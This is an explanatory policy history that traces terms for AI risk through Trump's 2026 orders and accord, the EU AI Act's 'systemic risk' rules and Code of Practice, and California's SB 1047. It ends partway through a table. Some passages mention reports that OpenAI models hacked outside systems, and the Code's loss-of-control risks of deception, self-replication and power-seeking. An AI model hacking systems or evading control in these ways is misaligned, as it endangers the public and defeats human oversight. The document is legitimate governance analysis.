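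The test for a covered frontier model includes only one of Biden's three dangers, hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its operators, would not qualify if it was poor at hacking. The word "safety" does not appear in the order, and "risk" appears only in "insider-risk", the danger that staff will leak or steal something.

The order addresses only human threats, namely foreign adversaries, intellectual property thieves and criminals. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". It does not address AI agents that break into computers without being told to.

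The order also directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful both to an attacker and to a hospital trying to fix its systems before they are attacked.

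The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Executive Order 14110. It also described covered models as "potential dual-use tools", although Trump's order does not use the term "dual-use".

### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Much of the writing on human extinction from AI is about such systems. In September 2026 the Trump administration adopted the word, usually written "super intelligence," as its name for AI in general.

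The term "super intelligence" first appeared in diplomacy. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 29 September Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to make the same change in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) gives its number as Executive Order 14434.

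The order's purpose section refers enthusiastically to "limitless opportunities" and contains no warning. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, presents the change as an attempt to improve the technology's public image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI.

The new name did not change the legal meaning. The order defines "Super Intelligence" as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, under section 9401(3) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Biden's order used the same definition for "AI". The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which includes email spam filters.

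The order applies to the executive branch's own documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite earlier presidential orders. Executive Order 14409 still uses the category "covered frontier model".

The term's meaning may narrow, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the advanced capabilities the order describes. If Congress adopted a definition that excluded ordinary software, legislators would again have to decide which systems count as advanced AI.

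### The White House accord

On the same day, Trump also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes it at length.

Each company promises four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, an internal team that confirms the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole arrangement.

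The accord's first layer deals with the dangers. Companies will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord therefore covers biological and chemical dangers and models that act against their developers' intentions, both of which Executive Order 14409 had left out.

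The clause on hacking recalls the Bletchley Declaration, which attributed some risks to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Both texts use "unintended" and "alignment", and neither suggests that a model might seek power. But the accord names hacking as a specific thing a model might do, because of recent events. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures and mentions that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems.

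Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies choose their own auditors and will meet regularly to develop standards. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Those on the signatories' side disagreed about how much the joint statement had settled. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu also mentions a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares, in which the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can be held liable for understating risks to investors, so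 it has a reason to use stronger language in a prospectus than in a joint statement with the president.

### Human control and incident reports in late 2026

The Washington summit also produced plans for a US-China communication channel for AI incidents and for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. Stan (2026) wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that it would cover the technology's "risks and benefits". The terms "incident" and "risks" do not show how large a danger the two governments had in mind.

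Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his hope that the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings between them.

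Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement concerns how much authority commanders give to a machine, whereas Biden's order was about a model that escapes oversight by deceiving people, which could happen even if no commander had given it authority.

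China's account was broader and kept the older name, AI. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's version of the remark, taken from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, has "security risks". Both phrases probably translate *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. The distinction Britain made in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, is therefore hard to express in Chinese.

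Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", but its reported remit includes biosecurity, the water supply, energy and financial services. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

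Such a rule would bring back, in a different form, the compulsory federal reporting that ended when Biden's order did. Biden had required companies to report on their training and tests whether or not anything had gone wrong. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The report must cover, among other subjects, the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

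### What happened to each term

The table follows the main elements of Executive Order 14110 through to November 2026.

| Element of the 2023 order | Outcome | Later wording or rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Dual-use foundation model" | Dropped | "Covered frontier model" is the nearest equivalent |
| 10^26 operations | Dropped | The NSA director sets a threshold of cyber capability |
| 10^23 operations for biological models | Dropped | No equivalent in Executive Order 14409 |
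| Compulsory reports | Dropped | Voluntary access to models; compulsory incident reports under study |
| Powerful cyberattacks | Returned as security | The only test for a covered frontier model |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Returned as security | "Biosecurity" and "chemical threats" in the accord |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Dropped | Not in Executive Order 14409 or among the accord's named areas |
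| Evasion of human control | Returned in part | Unintended hacking in the accord; human command in the talks with China |
| Federal definition of AI | Kept | Now also the definition of "Super Intelligence" |

Biden's definition did not use the word "frontier", so the first column does not list it. Trump applied the word to capabilities that America should lead in in his 2025 export order, and made it part of a security category in his June 2026 order. It describes how advanced a model is without implying that the model is dangerous, so an administration opposed to Biden's approach could use it in both orders.

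The definition of AI is the only later rule in the table that is part of a statute. The June 2026 scheme is voluntary for developers, and companies face no legal penalty for breaking the accord.

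## The EU AI Act and "systemic risk"

The European Union set its rules for the most powerful AI models in the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. One new leader cannot cancel the Act, whereas President Trump could end Biden's reporting duties in a day because they rested on an executive order. The Act calls the dangers of these models "systemic risk", a term older than the debate about advanced AI. The Act's definition of the term does not use the word "catastrophic".

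### Origins in finance and platform law

"Systemic risk" entered EU legislation after the 2008 financial crisis. A 2010 regulation set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for threats to the financial system as a whole. The regulation defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The usual example is a bank whose failure brings down the banks that lent to it.

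The Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms, gave "systemic risk" a broader meaning. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce their "systemic risks". The law does not define the term but lists four groups of risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to health, children and well-being. A single very large service can create such a risk by itself, without a failure spreading from one company to another.

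The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, did not use the term "systemic risk" for AI models. It classified AI systems by their intended use, with the strictest rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it was hard to classify this way. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that asked legislators to cover such models, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap obvious.

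In June 2023 the European Parliament added rules for foundation models. It defined these models by their broad training data, generality of output and adaptability to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". California later used almost the same wording in SB 53. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Parliament's article on these models did not call the risks systemic, set a compute threshold or create a separate category for the most powerful models.

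In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Under the compromise of 8 December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models would have some duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, and developers of models "with systemic risk" would have more. The text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024 listed the criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risk in Annex IXc, now Annex XIII.

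### The contribution of AI safety advocates

The AI Act's wording is good evidence that it drew on platform law. The Digital Services Act refers repeatedly to "actual or foreseeable negative effects", and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Annex XIII of the AI Act includes a threshold of 10,000 business users in the EU, the same number that the Digital Markets Act, another platform law, uses to identify dominant companies.

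Other passages in the Act come from the discussion of AI safety. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Bletchley Declaration, signed five weeks before the December compromise, had defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Act's Recital 110 repeats another phrase from the declaration, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and attributes this concern to "international approaches".

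The same recital mentions lower barriers to making weapons, automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, and models that copy themselves. All three also appear in Executive Order 14110. Safety researchers had also promoted a compute threshold in 2023, but the EU set its threshold ten times lower than theirs.

Safety advocates therefore influenced the test for which models the rules cover and the description of the dangers, but they did not supply the name "systemic risk". That older term may also have helped politically. Commission officials were already enforcing rules on systemic risk against large platforms, and governments worried about European start-ups could accept duties that seemed to concern only a few very large companies.

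### The definition in Article 3(65)

*Article 55*, an online copy of the Act's main duties for these models, reproduces the three-part definition of systemic risk from Article 3(65).

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only designs proteins would probably not qualify, whereas Biden's order had a special threshold for models trained on biological data.

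The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". So wide use could be enough to meet this part of the definition.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build products on a model and the people who use those products. If a model has a dangerous flaw, hundreds of products built on it may have it too. This part of the definition is closest to the meaning of "systemic risk" in finance.

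The Act's definition of systemic risk specifies no number of deaths or sum of money, unlike SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In a Q&A, the European Commission describes systemic risks more narrowly, as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models at any given time or from others with an equivalent impact. The phrase "large-scale harm" does not appear in the Act's definition.

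### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations

A hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, somewhat more than the outside estimate for GPT-4, illustrates how the rules work. Training it on the 10,000 chips assumed in the earlier comparison of thresholds would take about 35 days and cost roughly $30 million at 2023 prices.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a model can enter the systemic-risk category in two ways. It qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, measured with suitable technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when a model's training took more than 10^25 operations. Training the example model took three times that many, so the presumption applies before anyone has tested whether the model is dangerous. The same amount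 of training is 30% of the threshold in California's law.

The developer has to include in this total the computing used for the main training run, for generating artificial training data, and for fine-tuning before release.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that approves a 35-day run on 1 March knows the expected total that day, so its notice is due by 15 March, even if training has not started. If it had planned a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and later decided to extend it past the threshold, the two weeks would start from that decision.

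The developer can try to rebut the presumption when it sends the notice. It must show that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. It could argue that the model falls outside the definition of high-impact capabilities, since a model with GPT-4's level of compute is unlikely to match the leading models of late 2026, and submit test results showing how far behind the model is.

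This argument is possible because the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities moves as the best models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model can therefore remain above the threshold long after it is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can remove such a model from the systemic-risk category through the rebuttal procedure, but the developer has to prove its case. If its arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the category.

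The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The public would then know about the example model, but not necessarily how much compute its developer used.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that later fine-tunes the model takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's word for the company responsible for a model, only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold for fine-tuning at one third of the compute used to train the original model. For the example model, that is 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

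### Designation below the threshold

If a competitor trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and it performs as well as the example model, the Act does not presume that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

The Commission would apply the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute used, the kinds of input and output (such as text or images), performance on benchmarks, the effect on the internal market and the number of registered end users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, both of which matter for a system that acts on a computer without supervision.

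The market criterion is presumed to be met once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A popular model could meet it without being unusually dangerous, but this is only one criterion, and the Commission has to make an overall assessment before it designates a model.

A scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level, but the Commission decides whether to classify the model. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. He previously ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so a researcher from the field that popularised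 the language of extinction now helps apply the EU's more moderate term.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after at least six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. Only these developers have this right, so it does not cover the example model, which entered the category through the compute presumption.

### The four duties in Article 55

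Once the example model is in the category, its developer has four duties in addition to those that apply to all general-purpose models:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from its development, release or use;
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay";
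- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

Biden's order had covered many of the same topics but required only disclosure, while the EU Act requires developers to carry out tests, provide security and mitigate the risks.

The Act's threshold for a serious incident is much lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Serious incidents include the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer may therefore have to report an event that is far too small to be a systemic risk in itself. Uuk reported that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

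The developer of the example model would still have these duties if it released the model openly, because the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. For models that were on the market before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### From a broad recital to four specified risks

Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't name any. The Act's longest description of them is in *Recital 110*, which says they include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It then adds the list from "international approaches", which includes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control alongside bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. It ends with a chain reaction that might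 affect an entire city or field of activity, which is much closer to the term's origin in finance.

A developer testing a model against a list this long would have to decide where to start. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives more detailed instructions. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their duties. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

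A developer that signs has to write a framework for managing systemic risk and apply it at every major decision, such as the release of a new model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how the developer identifies the risks. It compiles a list from broad types of risk in one appendix, covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Another appendix names four specified risks that every signatory must examine:

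- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, where a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or increases the damage an attack could do.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

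These risks correspond closely to the four examples of dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues gave in *Frontier AI Regulation* two years earlier. Some of the experts who led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, had long worked on such risks. The influence of AI safety research is therefore clearer in the Code than in the Act's definition.

The Code is also more explicit about loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration. It lists deception, self-replication and "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible causes. The governments at Bletchley had dropped a similar idea from their October 2023 draft, and it reappeared in the Code five months after the Paris summit.

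For the example model, the developer would have to assess all four risks even if it expected to find nothing. It would assess another risk, such as discrimination, only if it identified that risk as systemic through its own process.

### The dispute over the list

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, it had moved to a supplementary list of risks that developers could consider. This mattered because most of the work the Code required of developers depended on the main list. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments that applied only to developers of systemic-risk models and two that applied to developers of all general-purpose models. The final safety chapter has ten commitments.

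Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to object. They argued that legislators had agreed on a broad definition of systemic risk and that a voluntary code should not rewrite it. Article 3(65) includes fundamental rights and society as a whole, and recital 110 lists discrimination and harm to democratic processes. If assessing such risks were optional, a developer could neglect them and still claim to follow the Code. Civil-society groups made similar objections.

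The argument for a shorter list relies on another part of the same definition, which says a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination is not, because simpler models can discriminate too. For example, a recruitment program trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can reject women's applications. Other rules, including the Act's own rules on high-risk uses, address that harm where it occurs. Companies also feared that a long list would require expensive assessments of models that posed little danger.

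This second argument justifies leaving out ordinary bias better than it justifies all of the drafters' omissions. A highly capable model used by thousands of employers could spread the same bias through a whole labour market, which would fit "at scale across the value chain". The final list is not entirely consistent either. Manipulation is one of the four specified risks, presumably because a more capable model could do it more effectively, even though propagandists manipulated people long before advanced AI.

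The final Code gave the critics part of what they wanted. Signatories must consider the broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, when identifying their model's risks. They may still conclude that a risk outside the four is not systemic for that model.

When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's public summary listed the four specified risks and a fifth, threats to fundamental rights. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". The Code's four risks are thus the minimum that signatories must examine, and the Commission evidently does not consider them a complete definition.

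Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither choice changed the companies' duties under the Act. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by "alternative adequate means".

### The other sense of "systemic risk"

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, the full version of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, uses "systemic risks" for a different group of risks than the Act does. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks are broad effects of AI's use across society that do not come directly from any one model's capabilities, such as job losses, market concentration in a few companies, and environmental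 damage.

| Risk | In recital 110 | One of the Code's four | Category in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Malicious use |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Malicious use |
| Manipulation of the public | Yes, as disinformation | Yes | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Malfunction |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | Malfunction |
| Labour disruption | Not named | No | Systemic risk |
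| Market concentration | Not named | No | Systemic risk |

None of the Code's four risks counts as a systemic risk in the report. The difference follows from the documents' purposes and is hardly likely to be due to ignorance, since Bengio chaired both the report and one of the groups that drafted the Code. The EU needed a category of models whose developers it could hold responsible, and an individual developer can test whether its model helps people make weapons, but not whether the whole industry will put accountants out of work.

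The report uses "systemic risk" in a sense closer to that of financial supervision. It discusses the danger of hospitals, banks and other institutions relying on the same few models, so that one fault could disrupt many of them at once. Under the AI Act, such a fault might count as a systemic risk if it arose from a model's high-impact capabilities, but market concentration alone would be a matter for competition law.

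A government that promises to address "systemic risks from AI" may therefore mean unemployment, biological weapons or both. The phrase refers to a legal category only in a text that cites the AI Act or repeats its definition.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of EU digital rules. The resulting regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force in late July 2026. Its recitals mention competitiveness, compliance costs and support for smaller companies. Legislators postponed several important rules but did not change the dates for systemic-risk models.

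| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for developers of systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
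| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The AI Act's "systemic risk" rules apply to the most capable AI models, whatever people use them for. They are separate from its "high-risk" rules, which apply to particular uses of AI, even when the technology is simple. Because the terms sound similar, reports of a delay to the high-risk rules could easily give the impression that the EU had postponed its rules on the most dangerous models.

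The legislators did not amend the definition in Article 3(65), the classification and duties in Articles 51 to 55, or the criteria in Annex XIII, apparently because the problems they cited for the other delays did not affect the systemic-risk rules in the same way. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those systems. For the systemic-risk rules, the Code was ready in July 2025, and the Commission supervises the models itself. The developers had also been subject to the duties for almost a year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant developers had signed the Code and were applying it. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The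 European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A recital describes systems that produce such images as "a severe risk" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Ministers at Seoul had used "severe" for risks from frontier AI, and EU legislators here use it for a much more familiar kind of harm.

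One amendment in the Omnibus affects the Code by removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity in the EU. The Commission must now publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. According to the recital on this change, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not provide a presumption of conformity. A signatory can therefore use the Code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission does not have to assume that the signatory complies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had described a presumption of conformity as a strong incentive to sign. The Act reserves it for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

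The Commission also kept its power to change the 10^25 threshold when technical progress requires it. The power runs until mid-2029 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also block an individual change within three months. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the Act would no longer presume that the example model had high-impact capabilities. Its developer would then have the Article 55 duties only if tests showed such capabilities or the Commission designated the model.

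## California's SB 1047: from "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

California's legislature debated SB 1047 while European officials were finishing the AI Act. The bill would have gone further than the Act in one respect, by barring developers from releasing a powerful model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so its terms never became law. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, dated from 7 February to 3 September. Over those seven months, the drafters replaced the bill's main term, its standard of care and part of its test for which models it covered.

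### SB 294 and the undefined frontier

The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had published an outline in September 2023 as SB 294. It was an intent bill, which cannot go through the normal legislative process at that stage of the year. Legislators use such bills to collect comments before they write the full text, according to Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. TIME reported that SB 294 targeted "frontier" systems, but Akin pointed out that Wiener had not defined them. The press release ties the duties to the computing power used in training but doesn't give a number.

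The release warns that future language models could make "large-scale societal harm" easier to cause, for example through biology or chemical weapons, but it sets no number of deaths or amount of damage. Its clearest demand is that companies tell the state which risks they are testing for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities. The release calls this "responsible scaling", a term Anthropic used in the title of its own safety policy later that month. Before there was a legal definition of these dangers, Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit AI safety research group whose founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the proposal.

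### "Hazardous capability" in the early versions

SB 1047 kept "frontier" in its title and in the name of a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but its duties applied to "covered models". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the version of 20 March. In that version, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, or one likely to perform as well as such a model on common benchmarks.

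Whether a covered model counted as dangerous depended on a further term, "hazardous capability". This meant that someone could use the model to enable any of four harms:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost at least $500 million;
- autonomous conduct by a model that does at least $500 million of damage and would be a crime if a human did the same;
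- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to a covered model. Harm caused with help from a chatbot that only repeated a chemistry textbook would not have qualified, because the person could have used the textbook instead.

The thresholds were inconsistent. A weapon counted only if it caused mass casualties, while a cyberattack counted only if it caused $500 million in damage. A cyberattack that shut down several hospitals and killed hundreds of patients, but caused $100 million in damage, could have qualified only under the fourth item. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but asked Wiener to remove the $500 million figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, it argued that developers would find the figure extremely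 hard to assess in preliminary testing.

The definition also covered abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate them. A developer therefore could not cite the model's refusals as proof that it was harmless.

The term "hazardous capability" mattered most before training, when the developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the planned model would have such a capability or come close to having one. A developer that could rule this out could certify that to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury and skip most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol, test the model after training and add safeguards before release.

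Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers could not train a model until they had shown it was safe, and could not show it was safe without testing it. The Judiciary Committee replied that the bill let developers train models they could not certify if they took the listed precautions. It expected most developers to be in that position.

"Critical harm" was in the bill from the start. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the version Wiener introduced on 7 February, defines it as any harm on the "hazardous capability" list. The text of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept this definition but renamed the developer's finding a "limited duty exemption" and made seeking one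 optional.

### "Critical harm" as the main term

The Assembly, the lower house, made the change after the Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June, proposed deleting "hazardous capability" and moving the list of harms to the definition of "critical harm". The committee said this would simplify the bill, which had alternated between the two terms. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records the amended text on 20 June, when "critical harm" became the main term, more than four months after it first appeared.

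A hazardous capability is a property of the model, and it remains even if the finished product refuses dangerous requests. A critical harm is an event, so a law that aims to prevent one has to specify how much risk is too much. SB 1047 used "unreasonable risk", which depends on who can use the model, how likely they are to try to cause harm, and how well the safeguards work. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and one offers access through a monitored service while the other lets anyone download the weights. Both models would have the same hazardous capability, but the second release could pose a much greater risk of critical harm.

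The change had less practical effect than this contrast suggests, because the March text already allowed developers to release a hazardous model with adequate safeguards. It prohibited release only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Legally, "hazardous capability" mainly served to determine which developers could claim the exemption. The same Assembly amendments abolished the exemption, partly because it made little sense to ask for an assessment of a model that did not exist yet. Every developer of a covered model then had to assess the model's risks, so the term was no longer necessary.

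The amendments also changed the scope. They counted mass casualties from cyberattacks and autonomous crime as well as from weapons, which covers the hospital example. They defined critical harms as those "caused or enabled" by a model, which more clearly covers a model acting on its own.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also removed the comparison with what could happen without the model. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the early text might not have covered because the robot's creator could have stabbed people without it. The committee instead excluded harms that result from publicly accessible information. It admitted that this solution was imperfect, since the information might be online only because another advanced AI had produced it.

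### Extinction in a committee analysis

The same analysis borrows language directly from AI safety advocates. It opens with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter published earlier that month by current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI. The letter's list of dangers starts with inequality and ends with "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". A page later, the committee repeats those words to describe the problem the bill addresses, and calls the amended text "a strong framework for effective oversight".

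Advocates also had a formal role as sponsors, the term used in California for organisations that help to develop a bill and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three: Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Both committees quoted that statement in full. They also cited the 2018 resolution in which the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar principles without imposing any duties.

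Even so, the bill's definitions did not mention extinction. A cyberattack costing $500 million met the definition of critical harm, although a large company could survive a loss of that size. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, nevertheless complained that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about machines run amok. That criticism fits the letter better than the bill, whose listed harms are weapons, hacking and crime. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered the criticism by citing the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported the bill.

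The letter may have had a more practical influence on the bill's whistleblower provisions. Its signatories wanted companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously. SB 1047 already protected employees who reported violations to the state, and the final version added a process for reporting anonymously within the company. It also protected employees who warned of an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including models too small to be covered by the bill's other requirements.

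### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable care"

Each phrase in the table describes how careful a developer had to be. The bill's 30 April and 16 May versions came between the versions in the first two rows.

| Version | Main standard | What the developer had to address |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 16 April | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | A hazardous capability, in order to claim the exemption |
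| 5 June | "reasonable assurance" | The same |
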